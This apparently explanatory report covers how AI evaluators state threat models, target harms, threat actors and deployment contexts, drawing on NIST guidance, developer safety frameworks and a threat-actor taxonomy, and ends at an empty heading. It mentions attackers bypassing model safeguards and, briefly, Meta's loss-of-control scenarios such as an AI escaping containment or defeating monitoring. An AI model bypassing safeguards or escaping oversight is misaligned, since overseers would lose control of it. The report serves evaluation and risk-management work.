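# Stating Threat Models and Target Harms in AI Evaluations, and Linking Them to Deployment Contexts and User Groups

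## What an evaluation measures and what a threat model adds

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, run to inform a claim or a decision. The model is the trained network, and the system is that network plus the software, tools and filters around it. The two can behave quite differently. The evaluator gives the model or system a set of tasks, records the output, grades it and reports a score or a finding. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Regulators, customers and outside researchers use them to check the developer's judgement.

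An evaluation score measures performance on the test's tasks under the test's conditions. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists other factors that affect whether anyone is harmed: the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors, how applications build on the model, and the defences society already has. Harm to public safety often requires several tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. For example, someone who wants to spread a disease still needs materials, equipment and a means of release. A threat model states the assumptions about these factors for a particular harm, so that readers can see which claim the score supports.

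### Kinds of evaluation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. To assess misuse risk, evaluators usually want to find the upper limit, so they test the model before the developer has added refusals and filters, and they use fine-tuning (further training on chosen data), careful prompting and extra software to raise its performance. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls these maximal capability evaluations. Even for these, the Forum prefers a specific threat model to an adversary with unlimited resources. One example is a thief who has the model but little computing power or data for fine-tuning it.

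Safeguard evaluations measure what a user can still get out of the model with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way in ordinary use. Confusing these types of evaluation leads to bad conclusions. A capability test run with the safeguards on can make a capable model look harmless if the grader counts refusals as wrong answers. A high score from a test version without safeguards is weak evidence about what users can get from the public product.

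Evaluators also choose among methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard, usually automated scoring, so results can be compared across models and over time. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and look for flaws or ways around the safeguards. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who have only ordinary tools. In the Forum's example, one group gets a frontier model, the other gets web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. Only the uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model's help, which is closer to the harm than anything the model does alone.

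Published definitions of "evaluation" differ. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the process of assessing an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it as a set of tasks that the evaluator presents to a model, but adds that others call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification in its notice for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Readers should therefore check what each report counts as an evaluation before comparing results.

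### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, with what help from the model, and what harm results. NIST calls this a threat profile, and its guidelines define it in two ways. Under the practice guidance, developers should identify the threat actors, the chain of tasks required to realise the harm, how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task, and the harms themselves. The glossary definition starts with the malicious task an actor might accomplish with the model, then adds the actor, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. The definitions largely overlap, but the practice guidance is better for designing tests because it includes the steps where the model is no help. If an actor cannot complete one of those steps, better model performance on the others may make little difference.

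A risk scenario is a concrete instance of a threat model, with its target, setting and time frame filled in. Gekker and colleagues give a threat model in which AI raises the abilities of cybersecurity experts until they can build weapons that only states could build before. In one of their risk scenarios, such an expert writes malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and attacks a reactor out of personal resentment. With the target and motive specified, an evaluator can ask which skills the attack would need. Gekker and colleagues place threat modelling after choosing the decision that the evaluation serves and before choosing which capabilities to test. They also warn that other papers use the same terms slightly differently. NIST's guidelines, for example, include an appendix on chemical and biological misuse that lists "threat scenarios" such as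 the release of a known transmissible agent that could seed an epidemic. These name an agent and an outcome but no actor, so they are broader than Gekker and colleagues' risk scenarios, and NIST offers them only as a starting point for more specific ones.

The target harm is the real-world damage that the evaluation should give evidence about, such as deaths in an outbreak, a power cut, or a patient taking the wrong dose. In these cases, a dangerous answer from the model is one step towards the harm. For some content, the output is itself the harm, or very nearly. NIST counts sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent among the current harms from misuse, and evaluators can test for these by examining the output directly.

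The threat actor in a threat model is the person or group assumed to misuse the AI model, described by skill, knowledge, money, time and other resources. One capability can belong to several threat models. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a state would use for different purposes. Much harm is unintended and involves no threat actor, as when a health chatbot gives bad advice to someone who asked in good faith. In such cases, the important thing to describe is the user group, a set of people who use the system and share traits that change the risk or the performance they need. Children and people writing in a second language are two examples.

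Deployment context covers the kind of access people have to a model, the tools and software connected to it, its safeguards, and the setting in which it is used. The biggest difference is between hosting a model and publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

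Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. NIST limits its guidelines to this added risk and asks developers to take account of the alternatives that threat actors already have, including existing models. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with web search but very little compared with last year's best downloadable model, even though the total risk has grown over the same period. Marginal risk is also not always the right measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of bias, where it can matter more whether a system shows harmful bias at all than how it compares with the alternatives.

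### One score, four readings

A hypothetical result shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a test describes failed laboratory procedures and asks what caused each failure and how to fix it. A model tested with its safeguards off answers 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for novices with a search engine and 65% for experienced virologists. The target harm is the deliberate release of a pathogen.

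| Actor and access | What the 70% suggests | What would test that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, hosted model | Possibly large help at a step that stops most beginners, if they can get past the safeguards | A safeguard evaluation, and an uplift trial with novices, who may not notice the wrong answers or have the hands to carry out the right ones |
| Expert, hosted model | Little new ability on average, perhaps some time saved; questions that pass for ordinary research may slip through filters | A trial on problems that experts tend to get wrong |
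| Novice, downloadable weights | The same possible help, with no safeguards that the developer can enforce; someone else may publish a copy with the refusals removed | An uplift trial using the altered model |
| Expert, downloadable weights | A floor more than a ceiling, since an expert can fine-tune the model on private data and connect specialist software | A capability test after that fine-tuning, with those tools |

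Uplift is the difference in performance between people with the model and people without it, so comparing the model's score with human scores does not measure it. A model at 70% and a virologist at 65% may be right about different questions, in which case the virologist with the model would do better than either alone. The 50-point gap between model and novice doesn't show how much the model would help the novice.

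Evidence from real models supports treating the two kinds of access separately, though hosting a model does not make it safe. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts to bypass safeguards. A developer who hosts the model can respond by closing accounts, tightening filters or withdrawing the model. NIST warns that once the weights have spread, the options for rolling back a release or preventing further sharing and modification are severely limited. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the 2026 edition of the same assessment, says that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

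The interpretation of a hosted model's result also goes out of date. In late 2025, the International AI Safety Report placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, an evaluator who finds the 70% result tolerable because the hosted model has safeguards should expect a downloadable model of similar ability fairly soon. That release would also change the baseline for marginal risk.

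### Two origins

The practice of specifying an attacker comes from computer security. It reached AI largely through research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. By the late 2010s that research had a credibility problem because researchers kept proposing defences that others soon broke. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blamed much of this on poor evaluation and asked that every defence paper state a threat model, with assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

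They argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and that without a threat model a claimed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". An attacker with no limits can tamper with the network itself, which no defence survives. A defender who has stated no limits can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. For image classifiers, researchers usually state the limit as a formula. An altered image x′ counts as an attack on the original x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two and ε is the largest change allowed. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. An attack that exceeds the stated limit may be informative, but it does not break the defence, which never covered it.

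Carlini and colleagues followed a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, which is to assume the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. They acknowledged that the small-change threat model fits real attackers poorly. They kept it because it is precise and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though passing does not guarantee that a system will withstand those.

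Work in this tradition treats the AI system as the target of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, or getting around its owner's restrictions on its use, which it calls misuse enablement. In a threat model about biological weapons, getting around those restrictions is an early step, and most of the steps that lead to harm come after it. A "threat model" in a paper on jailbreaks may therefore cover much less than one in a developer's report on dangerous capabilities.

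Attention to users developed separately, in the documentation of ordinary machine-learning products. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to failures discovered only after release. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each released model come with a one- or two-page record of its primary intended uses and users, and of uses that are out of scope. The record would also break results down by group, meaning people who share one or more characteristics, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure that mostly affects a few people. They compared this to car safety, where testers began using crash dummies with typical female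 characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

The out-of-scope entry on those first cards dealt with honest mistakes. One of the examples warned against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Building Trust* (2024) objected that "intended use" covered who would use a model and for what, but left out how, and proposed widening the entry to include all three. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) puts potential misuse cases among the out-of-scope uses, so that entry covers malicious users as well as honest mistakes.

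## Choosing the decision, the harms and the scenarios

People could misuse a general-purpose model in far more ways than an evaluator can test. Gekker and colleagues narrow these down in four steps. The evaluator names the decision that the results will inform, chooses the threat models and risk scenarios relevant to it, identifies the critical capabilities, and sets a threshold for each. A critical capability is a model ability that would remove a main obstacle to causing the harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it must take further action. The order of the steps is practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues leave experimental validation to future work. The steps are useful in practice mainly because each one removes tests the evaluator would otherwise have to build.

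### From the decision to the threshold

In Gekker and colleagues' running example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system. The worry is that software developers with no cybersecurity training could use it to attack critical infrastructure.

The decision comes first because it determines what the results must look like. If a computer turns the scores into a verdict with no further scrutiny, the pass mark must be enough to decide the verdict. If experts read the results, the evaluation can also report partial successes and how the model approached each task. The example assumes that experts read the results and that the decision maker cares only about the next year and about infrastructure in one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluator can drop every nuclear scenario.

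The evaluator next chooses the threat models and scenarios by asking which sectors matter, whether the developers already know the infrastructure, and whether they work there. The example keeps every sector but considers only insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure and turn against it. The plan therefore excludes outside attackers and the work they would have to do to get in.

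Gekker and colleagues treat a capability as critical if it removes a bottleneck, handles the hardest part of the work or lets an attacker operate at a much larger scale. An employed developer can already program and knows something about the site, so general coding, basic knowledge of the infrastructure and researching the target from outside aren't critical. The developer lacks skill in carrying out an attack, so the critical capability in this example is lateral movement, which means getting from one computer in a network to other, more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

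Evaluators must be able to measure the threshold without great difficulty, reaching it must make the feared harm more likely, and experts must be able to agree on whether a model has reached it. Any argument about where it lies should happen during design, before anyone has seen the results. In the example, code that basic security products would catch probably does no damage in a monitored network, so one candidate threshold is the ability to move through the network with a high probability of going undetected. The working version requires the system's code to move through the network and cause damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The evaluator can test this against the security products that local operators use now or will install within the year.

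The resulting test plan is short and specific, but it covers only part of the decision. A general release would also give outsiders access to the system. A model that is poor at lateral movement might still write emails that trick an employee into handing over a password. The insider tests can support a conclusion about insiders, but the decision maker needs tests of other scenarios before approving the deployment as a whole. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat model in advance is often not feasible, and recommend refining the list as the tests develop.

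### Filling in a threat profile

The insider example also shows how the four parts of a NIST threat profile shape a test plan. In the illustrative profile below, the actor is a developer at a power company who has a grievance and no security training, and the harm is a long power cut. The table lists the chain of tasks and the model's relevance to each.

| Task | Relevance of the model | Consequence for the test plan |
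|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | None, since the developer already has an account | No test |
| Find out which systems control the power supply | Low, since the developer knows the site or can ask colleagues | A brief check at most |
| Reach those systems from an ordinary work computer | High, since the developer doesn't know how | The main test of lateral movement |
| Run damaging code without raising an alarm | High | The same test, with standard security products running |
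| Keep the power off for days | Unclear, since staff may restore the systems or run equipment by hand | Advice from grid engineers |

The last row shows a weakness in the example's threshold. A model could pass the 10% mark without making a long power cut much more likely, because wiping a server doesn't necessarily cause one.

NIST advises developers to write these profiles before training a model. Developers can forecast the model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and should draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, measuring that risk in the new model becomes a priority.

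For each profile, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm, in numbers where possible. The likelihood estimate should reflect how many people might attempt the attack, their motives and means, physical barriers such as restricted materials, and society's defences. NIST also asks developers to estimate marginal risk. Harms can rank differently by marginal risk than by total risk, as two invented cases show.

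Suppose a hospital group faces a 30% yearly chance of a ransomware attack that would cost $50 million, and a new model would raise that chance to 33%. The expected yearly loss would rise by $1.5 million to 0.33 × $50 million, or $16.5 million. Suppose the model would also raise the yearly chance of an insider attack on the power grid, which would cost $2 billion, from 0.1% to 0.4%. The expected yearly loss from that attack would rise by $6 million to $8 million. An evaluator who ranks harms by total risk would test for ransomware first, but one who ranks them by marginal risk would first test for the insider attack.

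Real estimates are much less certain than these, especially for rare events. If the model raised the chance of an insider attack to only 0.15%, it would add $1 million, and ransomware would come first in both rankings. NIST therefore asks developers to state where their estimates are uncertain or sensitive to assumptions. It also suggests comparing earlier predictions with the actual effects of similar models, where those are known.

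Anyone citing this guidance, NIST AI 800-1, should call it a draft. NIST released the second public version in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists the status as "processing consultation". The similarly numbered documents that NIST has issued since then cover other subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft numbered AI 800-2, is about benchmarks, and AI 800-4 is about monitoring after deployment. The January 2025 draft therefore appears to be the current version of AI 800-1.

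### Selecting harms and recording the rest

A developer can draw up a long list of harms from past incidents, expert workshops, the law and other developers' lists, but needs explicit criteria to shorten it in a way that others can check. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) has four. The harm must be plausible, with a causal path that includes at least one scenario testers can simulate. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that without general-purpose AI, nobody could currently cause it at that scale, for that cost or with that level of skill. Its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

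OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adapts these criteria from an earlier Meta framework and adds that evaluators must be able to measure capabilities that closely track the harm. It defines a severe harm as one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

What counts as "net new" depends on the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers who compare each new model with earlier AI systems, because small increases can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Meta's criterion avoids this by excluding general-purpose AI from the baseline, and OpenAI's avoids it by giving the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.

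Requiring a harm to be measurable can also exclude a risk because nobody has built a good test for it, even if the risk is large. OpenAI puts such risks into "Research Categories" and continues to develop threat models and tests for them. Meta has a similar class of "emerging" outcomes, which includes AI systems that control drones or physical infrastructure.

These criteria suit catastrophes, but they would exclude most of what goes wrong in ordinary products. Bad medical advice, for example, is not new and rarely harms thousands of people at once. A hospital choosing which harms to test for in a patient chatbot should instead consider how badly a wrong answer could hurt one patient, how many patients are likely to ask the question, and whether a nurse or pharmacist would catch the error in time.

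Evaluators should record the harms they leave out as carefully as the ones they keep. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. The paper addresses misuse and misalignment and explains why it sets the other two aside. The table gives its reasons alongside those of Meta and OpenAI. The last column is an inference from each reason and doesn't come from the developers.

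| Risk left out or deferred | Reason given | What should reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons (Meta) | Access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of expert information | Evidence that models help people obtain or hide the materials |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons (OpenAI) | The physical barriers are high, and nobody can study the nuclear threat fully outside a classified setting | An arrangement for government specialists to test the model |
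| Persuasion (OpenAI) | It does not meet the definition of severe harm, and many remedies lie with society | A lower bar for severity, or evidence of larger effects |
| Mistakes by AI (Shah and colleagues) | Standard safety engineering makes severe harm much less likely than from misuse or misalignment | Use of the AI where one error could be disastrous |
| Structural risks (Shah and colleagues) | They often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily provide | An evaluation commissioned by a government or industry body |

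The persuasion entry shows how much an exclusion can depend on a definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, including influence operations and election interference. It sets a much lower bar for severity than the *Preparedness Framework*, counting single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The two documents are compatible, but a reader of only the *Preparedness Framework* could easily conclude that OpenAI does not manage manipulation as a serious risk. A useful record therefore includes the definition behind the exclusion and identifies who, if anyone, is handling the risk elsewhere. In this case, OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

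NIST asks developers to describe how they selected their threat profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. They can start with a grid of actors and targets and explain each empty cell, then look for real incidents that the grid would have missed. They also need to check which steps on the path to each harm their tests cover. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, test for critical information at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If a developer lists the tests used for each threat profile, as NIST recommends, outsiders can see which profiles have none.

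Meta justifies its coverage differently for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Its threat modelling found that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls. It therefore tests for threats to two of them, the ability to understand a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. This is efficient if the dangerous paths do depend on those controls failing. Meta acknowledges that it is still developing scenarios for two other failures: people losing the ability to oversee AI decisions effectively, and an AI escaping containment.

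Coverage is also a problem within a single capability. Software vulnerabilities come in so many forms that no set of tests can include them all. Gekker and colleagues recommend varying the vulnerability type, attack setting and programming language, and including overlapping tasks so that one lucky success does not decide the result. They also ask how many similar challenges a model must fail before an evaluator can conclude that the model cannot find other vulnerabilities of the same type, but they have no general answer.

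### Starting from outcomes or from capabilities

Meta calls its framework "outcomes-led". It begins with a catastrophic outcome, develops scenarios that could produce it, identifies the capabilities each scenario needs, and then chooses evaluations. One of its outcomes is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software. In the matching scenario, the AI finds and exploits flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and it works much more cheaply or quickly than is possible without frontier AI. This scenario requires an AI that can reliably find and exploit vulnerabilities in large, real codebases. Meta argues for working in this order because the outcomes it wants to prevent will change more slowly than the capabilities of any particular model.

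OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from the three areas of capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a threat model and up to two thresholds, called High and Critical. Evaluators can compare test results with these thresholds fairly directly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

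The two approaches often lead to similar tests. Both companies test whether a model could help relatively unskilled people make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's criteria also require a causal path to severe harm, so it has to consider outcomes before it can track a capability. The lists differ more on fraud. Meta includes fraud on a huge scale, which an attacker could achieve by combining several unremarkable abilities, such as running fake accounts and moving money. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern attacks on computer systems and do not mention fraud. However, a developer that tracks capabilities may notice a sudden improvement before anyone has worked out what harm it could cause.

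Starting from capabilities also makes it easy to leave out the actor. *Toward Risk Thresholds* finds that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, but doesn't specify for whom. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has nearly the same threshold but specifies "small organizations", which gives an evaluator a much better idea of the skills and money to assume. Whichever starting point a developer chooses, each threshold should be traceable to at least one scenario with an actor and a target.

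### What developers publish

The most detailed comparison of such documents covers twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for partial treatment with limited information, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

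The median overall score was 18%. Scores for identifying risks were slightly lower, with a median of 16% and a range from 7% to 32%. On risk modelling, or working out how a risk develops into harm, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score by linking catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios and enabling capabilities. xAI published five concrete steps for designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI, which Stelling and colleagues considered the industry's leading practice. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders cannot check how the companies ranked their scenarios.

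Companies also rarely explained their exclusions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left out particular areas of risk. Meta and OpenAI had published criteria for inclusion, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explained why the excluded areas did not meet them. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion partly supports this finding. OpenAI says that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm, but does not estimate how much harm persuasion could cause. Cohere gave a fuller reason for leaving out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks, saying that studies of them lacked mature methods and often lacked clear threat models. That is a reason to distrust the existing estimates, but it does not establish how large the risks are.

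The scores describe what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues did not count model reports or research papers, and they could not see internal work, so a company with good private threat models could score badly. Some companies also have a reason to withhold detail, because a full account of the steps to a weapon could help an attacker. Meta says it leaves out the detailed steps while it works out how to balance transparency with security. The criteria also give credit for having a process, even a poor one. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they describe their benchmark as aspirational. Even so, the scores are good evidence that an outsider usually cannot reconstruct a developer's threat models from its framework.

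Some of the scores are out of date. The 41% was for Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which the company has since replaced. The new version explains why nuclear and radiological risks remain outside the main list and describes workshops for identifying new catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic has also revised its policy since the assessment.

### Harms that nobody listed

Critics of fixed lists of harms have a strong case when the model is general-purpose. Such a model can end up in products and fields that its developer never considered, which NIST gives as a reason misuse is hard to anticipate. Evaluators who test only for listed harms will tend to find only those. Meta concedes that its threat modelling cannot rule out "unknown unknowns". Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on processes to identify unknown risks. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA came closest, with passing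 references to testing for new or emerging risks.

It is better to keep the list and set aside some of the testing effort for work without a fixed target, because an evaluator who drops the list still has to decide what to test. NIST suggests giving experts access to versions of the model that are still in training, so that they can experiment freely and look for other routes to harm. This can reveal a threat that nobody had thought of, which then becomes a new threat profile with its own tests. Failing to find a new threat is weaker evidence, because the result depends heavily on who the experts were and how long they had, so the report on the exercise should include both.

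Incidents are another source. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents to inform its risk assessments. Meta writes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. Real use shows what people attempt, including combinations of tools that no tester would have tried. But incident data is least useful for the harms that these frameworks mainly address. Meta and OpenAI select harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, so the first incident may be the catastrophe. Near misses and failed attempts are more useful for these harms. Developers will also see much less of how people use a model when they run downloaded weights on their own computers.

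Finally, developers can commit to revising the list. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and publishes a log of changes with reasons. The logged changes include adding loss of control as a risk area in April 2026 and extending Meta's main standard from models that could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to those that could "substantially contribute" to one. Without such a log, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had dropped a harm because of new evidence or because it had become inconvenient.

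Models and products change too quickly for a yearly review alone, so certain events should also trigger one. OpenAI reassesses a deployed model if the company allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that make its earlier reports no longer applicable. In the insider example, the evaluator should reopen the list if the system becomes able to operate a computer by itself, or if the decision maker starts to worry about outside attackers.

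## Describing who might misuse the model

The insider in the power-company example is unusually easy to plan a test around because their job determines which systems they can reach, what they already know and what they would need a model for. Developers more often describe threat actors with a label such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", which doesn't specify any of these. One evaluator might take "low-skilled" to mean first-year students with a chatbot and a free afternoon. Another might recruit a programmer who knows no biology but can retrain a model at home. Both could report that they tested low-skilled actors, but their results would not be comparable.

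Labels for actors' resources are just as vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A reader who doesn't know whether "moderately" means $5 million or $500 million can't judge whether Anthropic's tests were demanding enough.

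### Actors in twelve safety policies

Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve developers' safety policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the examples below, the descriptions range from fairly detailed to absent.

| Developer | Actor for CBRN weapons | Actor for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
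| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Microsoft | An expert with a relevant doctorate, or a medium-skilled actor with a science or engineering education | "Low-skilled", "low-to-medium skilled" or "well-resourced and expert" |
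| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | None |

Magic's cyber description comes closest to something an evaluator could use. It specifies an undergraduate, the time available and a computing budget, but not how many people work with the undergraduate or what equipment they have. Microsoft and Anthropic use education to explain some of their CBRN labels, but Microsoft does not explain its cyber labels this way. Evaluators can recruit people by education, although a degree is only a rough guide to ability, since two people with doctorates in biology may have very different laboratory experience.

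Vague descriptions also weaken other parts of the same policies. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of threat actors. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the most that a threat actor could get out of a model. Outsiders can't check whether a test meets either standard without knowing which actor the developer had in mind. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of threat actors, although they can't withdraw a model after release.

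Anthropic has become more specific since Zhang's survey. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons that refers to a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at top international universities. Under the threshold, the model would replace the expertise of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. An evaluator can use these details to set a budget and choose testers, but still has to guess the team's size, facilities and time.

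OpenAI's descriptions have changed less. When it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework*, which Zhang surveyed, remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document uses much the same actors, but adds "small organizations" to the cyber tiers. It defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" and does not define "expert".

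### Six attributes of a threat actor

Zhang proposes describing each actor by six attributes and assigning a tier for each one.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: writes prompts in existing products | Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters model weights | Pioneer: makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
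| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots the work alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery, innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one to four people who share all the work | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leadership | Specialised: 12–30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, formal knowledge management |
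| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: purpose-built and under the actor's control | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

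Technical sophistication means skill with AI. Prior domain knowledge is what the actor knows about, for example, microbiology or network intrusion before any help from the model. The tiers for domain knowledge take account of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words, so someone can understand a written protocol perfectly and still fail in the laboratory. An actor can easily rank high on one attribute and low on the other, so "low-skilled" is ambiguous.

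Organisational capacity matters because larger groups can divide up the work, recover from failures and pass on what they learn. Operational infrastructure is what the actor already has, and financial capacity is what they could buy. A group that owns a powerful AI chip can start work at once, while a group with only the $40,000 that Zhang gives as the price of one still has to find a seller. Privileged and dedicated infrastructure differ mainly in who controls them, since a university can take away a student's laboratory access. Time horizon includes preparation as well as the attack.

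Zhang submitted the taxonomy as a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University in June 2026. Zhang assessed it against published criteria for a good taxonomy but did not test it in use. The tiers allow 12,500 combinations of actor traits, so evaluators must still judge which few actors to test for.

One of Zhang's completed profiles describes a radicalised graduate researcher, with tiers S2, P3, C1, I2, F1 and T4. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, and has access to a shared university laboratory. They have less than $1,000 and pursue their aim for several months. Zhang reasons that such a person already knows the basic science and would gain more from help with planning and logistics. The evaluation should therefore prioritise multi-step planning tasks over recall of facts, and the testers should be doctoral or postdoctoral researchers rather than second-year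 undergraduates.

The profile also shows how easily two people could assign different tiers to the same actor. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer products. That fits the basic tier, but Zhang assigns the intermediate one, which is for people who run their own models. This matters because only the intermediate user can avoid a hosted product's safeguards by downloading a model. Before developers use the tiers to compare evaluations, someone should check whether independent evaluators assign the same tier to the same description.

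### A single scale of attackers

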